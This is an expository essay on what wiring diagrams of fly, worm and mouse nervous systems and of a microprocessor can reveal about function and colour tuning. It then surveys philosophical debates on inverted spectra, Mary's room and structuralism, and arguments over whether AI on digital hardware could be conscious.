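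| Cell type | Best single wavelengths | κ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tm5a | Ultraviolet | About 3 | About 0.7 |
| Tm5b | Violet | About 3 | About 0.7 |
| Tm20 | Blue | Between 0 and 1 | About 0.25 |
| Tm5c | Violet to green | Between 0 and 1 | About 0.45 |

Tm5a and Tm5b are therefore selective for hue, while Tm20 responds to its preferred colours almost regardless of saturation. The simple rule fitted Tm5c about as well as the more complicated one. Tm5a responded most to a mixture of short-wavelength ultraviolet and a little green, which no single wavelength can reproduce, just as no single wavelength looks purple to people.

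### What the loops do

The fly's photoreceptors inhibit the cells they connect to. If Tm cells had no other input, their responses would be inverted copies of the photoreceptors' responses, but recordings showed that they are not. The connectome revealed the other inputs. Tm5a gets about 20 per cent of its input synapses from its main photoreceptor and another 20 per cent from a cell type called Dm8. Roughly a tenth of the inputs to Tm5a and Tm5b come from Tm cells, including cells of the same type, and further loops run through intermediate cells. An earlier map covered only seven of the optic lobe's repeating columns, too few to show how common these recurrent connections are.

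An invented circuit shows how loops can sharpen tuning. Two cells prefer hues 60 degrees apart, and each subtracts half of the other's output from its own input, with a minimum output of zero. At the first cell's preferred hue, the inputs are 1 and 0.5, and the first cell's output of 1 is just enough to silence the second. Halfway between the two hues, both inputs are 0.87, and the cells reduce each other's output to 0.58. A 30-degree shift from its preferred hue therefore lowers the first cell's response by 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent without the loop. The fly's loops involve more cell types, and some of them are probably excitatory.

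Christenson and colleagues modelled the circuit, setting most connection strengths in proportion to the number of synapses. They used the recordings to set the remaining values, such as how strongly each cell type responds overall. The recordings also suggested that Dm8 cells excite Tm5b but inhibit Tm5a. Nobody could have told this from the synapses, because Dm8's transmitter can either excite or inhibit cells in flies. The model reproduced the cells' narrow tuning, and it fitted the recordings significantly better than versions with random strengths for the inputs to the Tm cells.

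When the team removed the connections among Tm cells from the model, Tm5a, Tm5b and Tm20 responded to a wider range of colours, and Tm5c did not change. They then tested this in living flies by making one cell type at a time produce tetanus toxin, which stops a cell from releasing transmitter but not from responding. Tm5a, Tm5b and Tm20 again became less selective, and Tm5c kept its tuning. A cell type's output therefore affects its own tuning, which is good evidence for the loops. But the toxin blocks all of that output, so the experiment doesn't show which loops matter most.

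The loops were identified from the connectome, the tuning from recordings, and the receptors' sensitivities from separate measurements. Without those sensitivities, the diagram would show that the circuit compares inputs but not which hues it compares, the same problem as with the unit with swapped cones.

### Predicting activity from a connectome

Christenson and colleagues already had recordings from the cells they wanted to explain, but Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) tried to predict cells' responses without recordings in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. They built a network of 45,669 model neurons with the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting pathways. Cells of the same type shared properties, which left only 734 unknown values. The team set these by training the network to detect motion in videos, a task the real circuit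 is thought to perform.

The team trained 50 versions of the network and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies. Together, the ten correctly predicted whether a cell responds more to light getting brighter or dimmer for all 32 cell types where the answer was known. They also identified T4 and T5, the best-known cells that respond to motion in a particular direction. According to the paper's summary, the team measured only connectivity, but they also trained the network on a task and used gene activity to work out which connections excite and which inhibit.

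In some of the 50 versions, the cell type T4c responded to upward motion, as it does in real flies. In others it responded to downward motion, and in the rest it had no preferred direction. The versions with upward cells did best at the task, but only slightly, with an average error of 5.297 compared with 5.316 for those with downward cells. Identical wiring, trained on the same task, can therefore produce a cell that responds to either upward or downward motion. Knowing T4c's real preference was enough to select the right versions, which also had the right responses in two other cell types.

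Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, tested whether wiring and recordings from a few neurons are enough to predict the activity of the rest. In their simulations, one network stood in for a brain, and a second had the same wiring but unknown cell properties. After they trained the second network to match the activity of a few neurons in the first, it predicted the activity of the others well above chance. The method failed without the wiring. The number of recordings needed depended on the complexity of the network's activity, not on its size.

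Sparse wiring also makes activity easier to predict. Lappalainen and colleagues ran a similar test on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. The typical correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85 when the networks had 10 per cent of the possible connections, but 0.38 when they had 80 per cent. Adding even a rough estimate of each connection's strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density.

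Research on mammals is less advanced. Ding, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2024), in *Cell type-specific connectome predicts distributed working memory activity in the mouse brain*, used a connectome that distinguishes cell types. In *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, networks based on the wiring of nearly 12,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex did better on decision-making tasks than networks without these constraints. This suggests that cortical wiring is a good starting point for training, but it does not show what the mouse's cells respond to. *Grand challenges for systems neuroscience* (2026) reports that researchers now have both recordings and wiring for hundreds of thousands of cells, but still lists mapping anatomy in enough detail to explain function as a challenge for the field.

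### The roundworm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers published a map of their connections, called a connectome, nearly 40 years ago. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how well that map predicts which neurons influence which. They used light to activate neurons in the heads of 113 worms, one neuron at a time, and recorded how the others responded, collecting data on 23,433 pairs. They compared the results with a simulation that took the strength of each connection from the connectome and used gene activity to set whether it excites or inhibits.

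Pairs that the simulation linked strongly tended to have stronger responses. But its predictions across all pairs were worse than guessing the average response for each one. Adjusting the strengths and signs to fit the measurements helped, but the match was still poor.

One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to other cells without crossing a synapse. Predictions were somewhat better for mutant worms that lack much of this signalling. Such chemicals can reverse the effect that a connection seems to have. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with one transmitter, but it excites AIY by releasing a small protein-like molecule.

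In *Connectomes*, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) call connectomes necessary but not sufficient for understanding the brain, and list many things that connectomes omit. The table gives the main omissions and the evidence from flies and worms on whether they matter.

| What a map of synapses omits | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|
| Whether a connection excites or inhibits | Without the signs, the fly motion network no longer predicted which cells prefer brighter or dimmer light |
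| How strong a connection is | Without synapse counts, the fly network could predict that T4 and T5 detect direction, but not which direction they prefer |
| The properties of each cell | With random values for these and for synapse strength, the fly network predicted direction poorly, and merging its cell types into three broad groups was about as bad |
| Chemicals released outside synapses | Predictions improved in worms that lack many of them |
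| Neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how whole circuits respond) and the animal's current state | The same pair of worm neurons often responded differently from one trial to the next, which Randi and colleagues attribute partly to these |

*Connectomic Constraints on Computation in Feedforward Networks of Spiking Neurons* (2014) supports the entry on cell properties. It proves that, under very weak assumptions about how neurons behave, a two-layer network can do exactly what any deeper network without loops does. Researchers therefore cannot use the number of layers in a wiring diagram to rule out any computation until they know more about the cells.

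The worm's results look much worse than the fly's, but the tests were different. Lappalainen and colleagues mostly checked what kind of stimulus each cell prefers, while Randi and colleagues checked the size of the response in every pair of neurons. Only the fly network was trained on a task. The worms were also immobilised and came from a strain that is less active than normal. Even so, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved, though it says some features of the wiring predict function, especially in the circuits for movement.

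### A complete map of a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether a perfect map is enough to explain a system whose components are all simple and fully understood. They applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. They had a complete diagram of its 3,510 transistors, accurate enough to simulate the chip playing *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

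Jonas and Kording used an algorithm for finding cell types to sort the chip's transistors by their connections. It found several groups, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. They also disabled transistors one at a time. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of 1,565 others had no effect. Some transistors were essential to only one game, but calling one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be a mistake, because it does a small general job, such as helping to add two numbers. Jonas and Kording concluded that these methods found real patterns but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

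Jonas and Kording needed a wiring diagram to simulate a microprocessor, so they do not think such diagrams are useless. Kyllmann and Keesey use the same comparison between brains and chips to defend wiring diagrams, and argue that nobody could reverse-engineer a microprocessor without one. The two pairs disagree mostly about how much researchers can learn from a diagram once they have it.

Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, showed that researchers can sometimes work out what a cell does from its wiring before anyone records from it. Nobody had recorded the visual responses of the fly's Dm3 cells, which come in three types. Their main input is from Tm1 cells, one for each "pixel" of the fly's eye. Seung found that the Tm1 cells connected to a Dm3 cell typically lie in a short row, and so predicted that the Dm3 cell would respond best to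 a line at the same angle as that row, with a different angle for each type. Kyllmann and Keesey report that later recordings confirmed the prediction. They also describe two cell types whose wiring resembled a switch between two kinds of visual neuron, and later experiments found that aggression in flies depends on that switch.

Seung's prediction still relied on earlier recordings, which had shown that a Tm1 cell responds to a spot about one pixel wide. The angle of a line is also easier to read from anatomy than a hue is, because the map shows the shape of the row of inputs but not the pigment that makes a receptor sensitive to blue.

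### Stored in the wiring or sent along it

Another difficulty is that the microprocessor runs *Donkey Kong* or *Space Invaders* with the same wiring, because it reads each game's program from memory. An engineer who studied only the wiring could not learn what is in either game.

In *What kind of network is the brain?*, Mollon, Takahashi and Danilova ask whether the long-range connections of the human cortex form a neural net or a communications network. In a neural net, the pattern of connections itself represents the world, whereas in a communications network the same fibres carry different information at different moments, as a telephone cable does.

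Suppose three fibres run between two areas of the brain. In a neural net, one might always signal red, another green and the third blue. An anatomist who traced the first fibre back to the eye, and knew what the receptors respond to, could find out that it has to do with red. In a communications network, the pattern on–off–on across the three fibres might stand for red now and for a square a second later. Tracing the fibres would show only which areas exchange messages. To find "red", the anatomist would have to record the messages and work out the code. The mechanisms that write and read the code at each end might still be in the wiring.

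The fly's Tm5b cells fit the first description, because their connections make them respond to a particular range of hues. The attention heads that link words to scenes in small language models are closer to the second, because the same weights pass on information about a book in one text and a toy in another. The stroke study doesn't show which description fits the connection between language and visual areas in people. Damage to that connection could reduce knowledge of colours whether the connection stores the knowledge or only carries it.

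### From a fly's hue signal to "red"

None of the fly's hue cells detects red. Christenson and colleagues take the fly's visible spectrum to end at about 560 nanometres, where people see yellowish green. They define hue by what the fly's receptors absorb rather than by how the fly behaves, and they say it is unclear what these signals correspond to in its visual experience. The cells might serve a few specific behaviours instead of representing colour in general. Many studies of colour vision in fruit flies have concentrated on blue and green light, so they reveal little about cells that prefer violet or mixtures with ultraviolet.

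Primates also have hue-selective cells, some of which respond to narrow ranges such as orange or purple. Christenson and colleagues suggest that recurrent connections produce this selectivity in primates as well, but they tested only flies. Even a cell's tuning to red would explain little of what a person knows about the colour, such as that ripe tomatoes are red, that stop signs have to be red, and that crimson counts as red but orange does not. People blind from birth can know much of this without any hue signals from their eyes. Finding this knowledge in anatomy would require a far larger wiring map than the fly's, because the human brain has up to 850,000 times as many neurons, by Kyllmann and Keesey's figures.

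## Would the full structure tell us what red looks like?

Christenson and colleagues could not say what a fly's hue signals are like for the fly, and the same question arises for people. Suppose the engineer had a complete, labelled diagram of someone's visual system, including every cell's response to a ripe tomato. Could another person match the diagram exactly but see the tomato differently? Would studying the diagram tell the engineer how the tomato looks?

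### The inverted spectrum

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke supposed that violets might look to one man the way marigolds look to another, and vice versa. Both men would still call violets blue and marigolds yellow, because each had learned the words from the flowers. Modern versions usually swap red with green, so that a tomato looks to one person the way grass looks to another.

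This would show different things depending on how alike the two people are in other respects. The table follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, and the last column applies each case to the engineer.

| What Invert and Nonvert share | What their difference would refute | What could not settle how red looks |
|---|---|---|
| All their behaviour | Behaviourism, the view that the mind is nothing over and above behaviour | Colour naming and similarity ratings |
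| Functional organisation, meaning what causes each inner state and what it causes | Functionalism, the view that this organisation determines mental states | A diagram of what every state does |
| Their entire physical make-up | Physicalism, the view that physical facts determine all the others | Any physical description, including a complete wiring diagram |

The cases become harder to accept further down the table. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor argued in 1972 that functional duplicates could differ, because the idea contains no contradiction. But people could once suppose without contradiction that gold had an atomic number other than 79, and that turned out to be impossible. If being conceivable were enough to make something possible, philosophers would not need inverted colours, because they could imagine a functional duplicate with no experiences at all, which they call a zombie.

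Sydney Shoemaker argued in stages that a person's colour experiences could be inverted without anyone being able to detect it. A woman wakes up to find that blood looks green and grass looks red. She slowly relearns her colour words, then forgets how things used to look. Her behaviour is now normal, although her colours are still inverted. If this can happen to an adult, someone could be born that way. Critics including Daniel Dennett doubt that her colours would still be inverted. If she uses the words as she always did and nothing seems wrong to her, her old experiences may have come back.

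Block's "Inverted Earth" changes the surroundings instead. It describes a planet where everything has the opposite colour and the inhabitants use "red" for green. A visitor wearing lenses that reverse colours notices nothing odd. A green fire hydrant looks red to her, and she calls it "red". Block argues that after 50 years there, her word "red" refers to green, as her neighbours' word does, though hydrants still look the same to her as they did at home. If he is right, what a colour word refers to can change while things look the same to the speaker.

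### What Mary learns

Frank Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982) contains the definitive version of the knowledge argument, according to Gertler (2005) in *The Knowledge Argument*. Mary is a scientist who has always lived in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. Like people blind from birth who have learned the hue circle, she knows how red relates to the other colours. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. As Alter (2017) summarises the reasoning in *Knowledge argument*, Mary learns what it is like to see in colour, so the complete physical truth is not the complete truth, and physicalism is false.

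If the Mary argument succeeds, the engineer's diagram leaves out a fact about red. A weaker conclusion is that the diagram determines how red looks, but nobody can work out how it looks from the diagram. On that view, two physically identical people would see red alike, and Mary would still be surprised when she first saw it.

Some philosophers deny that Mary learns anything. She would be hard to fool about colours. She knows that the strongest yellow is much lighter than the strongest blue, so she could probably tell which of two unlabelled patches was yellow. But identifying a colour on sight is different from knowing beforehand how it would look.

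David Lewis accepted that Mary gains something but denied that it is a fact. He thought she gains the ability to remember red, picture it and recognise it by sight. A person can know all the mechanics of cycling and be unable to ride, but this doesn't show that mechanics leaves out a fact about bicycles. The engineer could likewise have a complete description of colour vision and be unable to picture red.

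*Jackson: Epiphenomenal Qualia*, a set of university course notes, gives an objection from the philosopher Michael Thau. Suppose someone spends years in a room without red, keeping all of Lewis's abilities but never using them. When she sees a tomato again, she might reasonably say that she had forgotten what red was like, so knowing what red is like cannot be the same as having the abilities. Lewis's defenders could reply that she had not forgotten, since she could have pictured red at any time if she had tried.

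Other philosophers think that Mary becomes acquainted with red, as you get to know a city by visiting it, or that she learns an old fact in a new way. Jackson later gave up the argument. On all these replies, physicalism can still be true, but reading the diagram can't replace seeing red.

### Which inversions could go unnoticed?

Locke thought that nobody could detect an inverted spectrum. In 1999 the psychologist Stephen Palmer tested this claim against what researchers know about colour. He restates the argument in *Consciousness and Isomorphism*. An inversion can escape notice only if it preserves every relation between colours that people can report. The table adds these relations one at a time.

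| What people can report | An inversion this would expose | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Which hues are more alike | None that turns or flips the whole hue circle | Any rotation or reflection of the circle |
| Which hues look pure, with no trace of another | Reversing the rainbow, since "purple" would look pure and "red" would not | Swaps that put pure hues in the place of pure hues |
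| How light the strongest version of each hue is | Swapping yellow with blue, since "blue" would look lighter than "yellow" | Red with green; blue with yellow and black with white; or all three pairs together |

The second row leaves eight arrangements, counting the normal one. They are the same eight that preserve every distance between four evenly spaced hues.

Other irregularities make the three remaining inversions less plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can distinguish more shades between red and blue than between green and yellow, which counts against swapping all three pairs. Yellow also turns brown when it darkens, while blue still looks blue as its lightness changes. Swapping only red and green is the most plausible of the three. Someone with that inversion might find it strange that English has basic words for orange and purple, which both look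 partly red, but none for yellow-green or blue-green. Palmer doubts that this would reveal the inversion, because a lifetime of using English might make its categories seem natural.

Red and green may even look swapped to some people. One genetic variant puts the M pigment into L cones, and another puts the L pigment into M cones. Either one alone causes red-green colour blindness. A person with both would have the pigments exchanged and could tell red from green normally. Palmer thinks such people should exist, although nobody has found one. But exchanged pigments would reverse how colours look only if the rest of the visual system treated each cone's signals as usual. A brain that grew up with exchanged pigments might organise itself around the signals it received, and tomatoes would still look red.

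Smaller differences between people are well documented. In a 1968 experiment with 50 people, the wavelength that looked pure green ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres. A light 15 nanometres from a person's own pure green looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to them, so the same light can look pure green to one person and bluish to another. Researchers found these differences because they show up in behaviour.

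### The same relations between different qualities

Irregularities in colour space rule out an inversion only if both people have the same set of experiences but connect them to different things. CIELAB coordinates can illustrate this if we let them stand for experiences. Changing the sign of a* swaps reddish and greenish but keeps every distance the same, because the distance formula squares the differences. It moves screen red from (53, 80, 67) to (53, −80, 67), which is not a screen colour because a screen's a* at that lightness goes no lower than about −57. This inversion is therefore impossible if Invert can have only the experiences that the screen gives Nonvert. But if Invert can experience greens more vivid than any of those, the inversion is possible and similarity ratings would not reveal it.

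Palmer goes further and suggests that another person's colour experiences might be nothing like Nonvert's, or might not exist, without any difference in the person's behaviour. He conjectures that behaviour can reveal the structure of a person's experiences but nothing more about them, and he calls this limit the isomorphism constraint. Two sets of experiences are isomorphic if they have the same structure in Newman's sense.

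He compares this with geometry. In three-dimensional projective geometry, every theorem stays true if you swap the words "point" and "plane" throughout. For example, any two points lie on exactly one line, and any two planes meet in exactly one line. The theorems therefore cannot determine which things are the points.

Palmer thinks biology might reveal a little more than behaviour does. He imagines a drug that exchanges the pigments in two types of cone. People who took it could report that blood now looked green, so researchers would learn that this biological change swaps red with green. If they then found someone who naturally had the exchanged pigments but was otherwise just like Nonvert, Nonvert could take the drug to find out how the world looks to that person. This assumes that differences in experience come from differences in biology and that researchers have not missed a relevant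 one. Palmer considers the chances of completing the whole programme vanishingly small.

### Is a colour just its place among the others?

Palmer's constraint leaves something unknown only if an experience is more than its relations to other experiences. Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, denies that anyone can coherently describe two sets of experiences that differ in quality but have all the same relations. Quality-space theory, associated with the philosophers Austen Clark and David Rosenthal, uses a similar idea to explain what colours are like. It builds a space from the differences a creature can detect and identifies each quality by its position in that space. To look red is then to occupy the position between orange and purple, opposite green, and so on. On this view, if Invert's colour experiences have all the same relations as Nonvert's, colours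 look the same to both.

This account has trouble with symmetry. Among four evenly spaced hues, red and yellow have the same pattern of distances to the rest. Yet a person with only those four hues would presumably see red and yellow as different, and their positions cannot explain the difference. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon avoid the problem by arguing that every possible quality space is asymmetrical. Shoemaker's example of someone who sees only black, white and greys challenges this claim, because that range seems reversible. Littlejohn, in *On the Coherence of Inversion*, argues that one strategy for proving undetectable inversion impossible proves too much, and that even people drawn to functionalism may reasonably remain undecided.

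Naotsugu Tsuchiya, who worked with Kawakita on matching colours between people, and the mathematician Hayato Saigo proposed a relational approach based on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the relations between them. The Yoneda lemma implies that an object's relations to everything in its category determine the object, up to isomorphism. Of the four hues, only red is at distance 0 from red, 1 from yellow and blue, and 1.41 from green. But these distances identify red only while the other hues keep their names. Two people's experiences form separate collections with no shared names, so eight pairings of the hues fit equally well. The lemma is therefore a reason to study relations, but it does not prove that people with matching relations see the same colours.

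More relations could reduce the number of possible pairings. Van Gulick (1999), in *Out of sight but not out of mind*, argues that what a colour is like also depends on relations outside colour space. Wittgenstein imagined that red and blue had changed places overnight for someone, who then remarked on how cold the glowing coals looked. If red feels warm for reasons other than learning, swapping it with blue would also disturb its relation to temperature. Someone could still ask whether all of a person's experiences, including warmth, might differ together. Harrison would call that question incoherent, and Palmer would say that we could not answer it by studying behaviour.

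### What matching people's colours can establish

Tsuchiya, Oizumi and their colleagues call the pattern of relations among a person's experiences a "qualia structure", and they use label-free matching to compare these patterns between groups. Allen takes their hypothesis to be that people have the same experiences if and only if those experiences have the same overall structure. He points out that a language model's colour similarities can also match people's, and that this match does not imply that the model experiences colour.

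A structuralist can answer that structure determines which experiences a conscious being has, but not who is conscious. That answer is consistent, though it means a match cannot rule out a zombie. It also requires the ratings to reflect experience, and GPT-4's ratings show that a system can produce the right numbers without doing so by reporting experience.

The hypothesis also implies that if each colour gets its character from its relations to all the others, changing one relation changes every colour. Colour-blind people, for whom red and green are close together, would then see even blue and yellow differently from everyone else. A milder version could hold that the more alike two structures are, the more alike the experiences are. Kawakita and colleagues are careful about whether people see colours the same way. Oizumi describes one group's red as "relationally equivalent" to another's,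 and the University of Tokyo's announcement calls the question impossible to answer at present.

Brain scans provide another kind of evidence. In *Large-scale color biases in the retinotopic functional architecture are region specific and shared across human brains* (2025), Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels predicted which colour a person was looking at, using a simple classifier trained only on other people's responses to colour. They aligned the brains by how each person's visual cortex maps the visual field. The predictions were better than chance in several areas, including V1 and human V4, because different parts of these maps respond more strongly to different colours, in a pattern that is similar from person to person.

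This goes beyond matching similarity ratings, because the same colours produce similar patterns in corresponding places in different brains. It makes it less likely that there is a biological difference large enough to swap most people's colours. But the classifier learned which light produced each pattern, and nobody could have given it a label for how the light looked. To infer that the colours look alike, one has to assume, as Palmer does, that similar brains have similar experiences, and also that the similarities the scanner detected are the ones that matter.

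### When two circuits do the same job

Scientists also disagree about which description of a system settles what it experiences. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts the major theories by whether they explain experience in terms of behaviour, computation, the system's internal causal structure, the whole organism, or the organism together with its environment.

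Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed and developed with Christof Koch, explains consciousness in terms of causal structure. In an interview excerpted in JPT, Koch sums up the theory as the claim that "any physical system that has causal power onto itself is conscious". A quantity called Φ (phi) measures, roughly, how much of this power belongs to the whole system and not to its parts taken separately. What the experience is like depends on how each part, and each combination of parts, constrains what the system could have been doing a moment ago and could do next. On this theory, seeing red is having one such pattern of causes and effects, and seeing green is having another.

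Wiring can therefore matter even when it makes no difference to what a circuit computes. In the invented circuit used earlier to explain the fly's loops, two hue cells each subtract half of the other's output, and inputs of 0.87 settle at outputs of 0.58. A cell with no loop gives the same output if it takes four-thirds of its own input and subtracts two-thirds of its neighbour's:

(4/3 × 0.87) − (2/3 × 0.87) = 0.58

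This one-way version, with a floor of zero and a ceiling equal to the cell's own input, reproduces the looped circuit's settled output for every pair of inputs. Measuring only those inputs and settled outputs would not be enough to tell the circuits apart. But by Koch's standard, only the looped circuit has causal power over itself.

The theory would still not connect the experience to red things. If someone swapped the cones that feed a circuit without changing the circuit, each of the circuit's states would feel the same as before, but different lights would produce it. No one has used the theory to derive how red looks, either. Exact calculations are practical only for very small systems, and an engineer who had the complete causal pattern for red would be no more able than Mary to picture the colour.

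### Digital hardware

For an artificial network, the relevant wiring would be that of the computer. A network's weights are usually numbers in a chip's memory, so the engineer's diagram shows connections that the chip only simulates. In an interview excerpt in Communications of the ACM, Koch says a supercomputer simulating a brain in full biological detail would not be conscious, because its integrated information would be tiny whatever program it ran. He thinks machines built differently might be conscious, such as neuromorphic computers, whose circuits physically resemble networks of neurons.

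Tononi, Block and the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in a 2026 *Nature* article that AI on today's digital hardware is very unlikely ever to be conscious. Mitchell (2026), in *Could AI become conscious?*, sets out their three reasons and replies to each. Mitchell agrees that current systems are probably not conscious.

They first argue that intelligence and consciousness are different things. Mitchell accepts this but notes that it implies nothing about future systems. They also reject the assumption that the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever carries it out. Mitchell agrees if "computation" means strings of the simple logical steps that transistors perform. But neuroscientists can describe what a circuit does, such as adding up evidence until it reaches a threshold, without assuming that the brain works in such steps. So functional organisation might determine experience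 even if the brain is not a digital computer.

Their remaining argument is that what a brain does cannot be separated from what it is made of. They mention electrochemical synapses, electromagnetic fields, metabolism and the way living things maintain themselves. Mitchell finds little evidence that any of these matters for consciousness. For colour, the objection is that nobody has explained why red would look like something to a system with a metabolism but not to one with the same organisation and no metabolism.

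Mitchell overstates the article by treating it as arguing that conscious AI is impossible in principle. The phrase Mitchell quotes from it is "extraordinarily unlikely", and *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) separates arguments that digital consciousness is improbable from arguments that it is impossible. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, also says that he does not aim to show that a conscious artefact is impossible, only that it may have to be more like a living thing than a conventional computer is. Koch's neuromorphic machines need not be alive, so people who doubt digital consciousness can disagree about what digital computers lack.

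*Unconscious by default?* (Fleming, 2026) objects to how the *Nature* article separates intelligence from consciousness. The *Nature* article defines intelligence as performing functions of any kind, so any ability an experiment can measure counts as intelligence, and no experiment could provide evidence of consciousness in a machine. By that definition, a machine that passed all of Palmer's behavioural tests for normal colour vision would show only that it was intelligent. Fleming points out that research on human consciousness has progressed by comparing what people can do with a stimulus they consciously see and with one they do not. Fleming thinks experiments should determine whether those abilities depend on biological details, and that if they do, engineers might one day reproduce the details in silicon.
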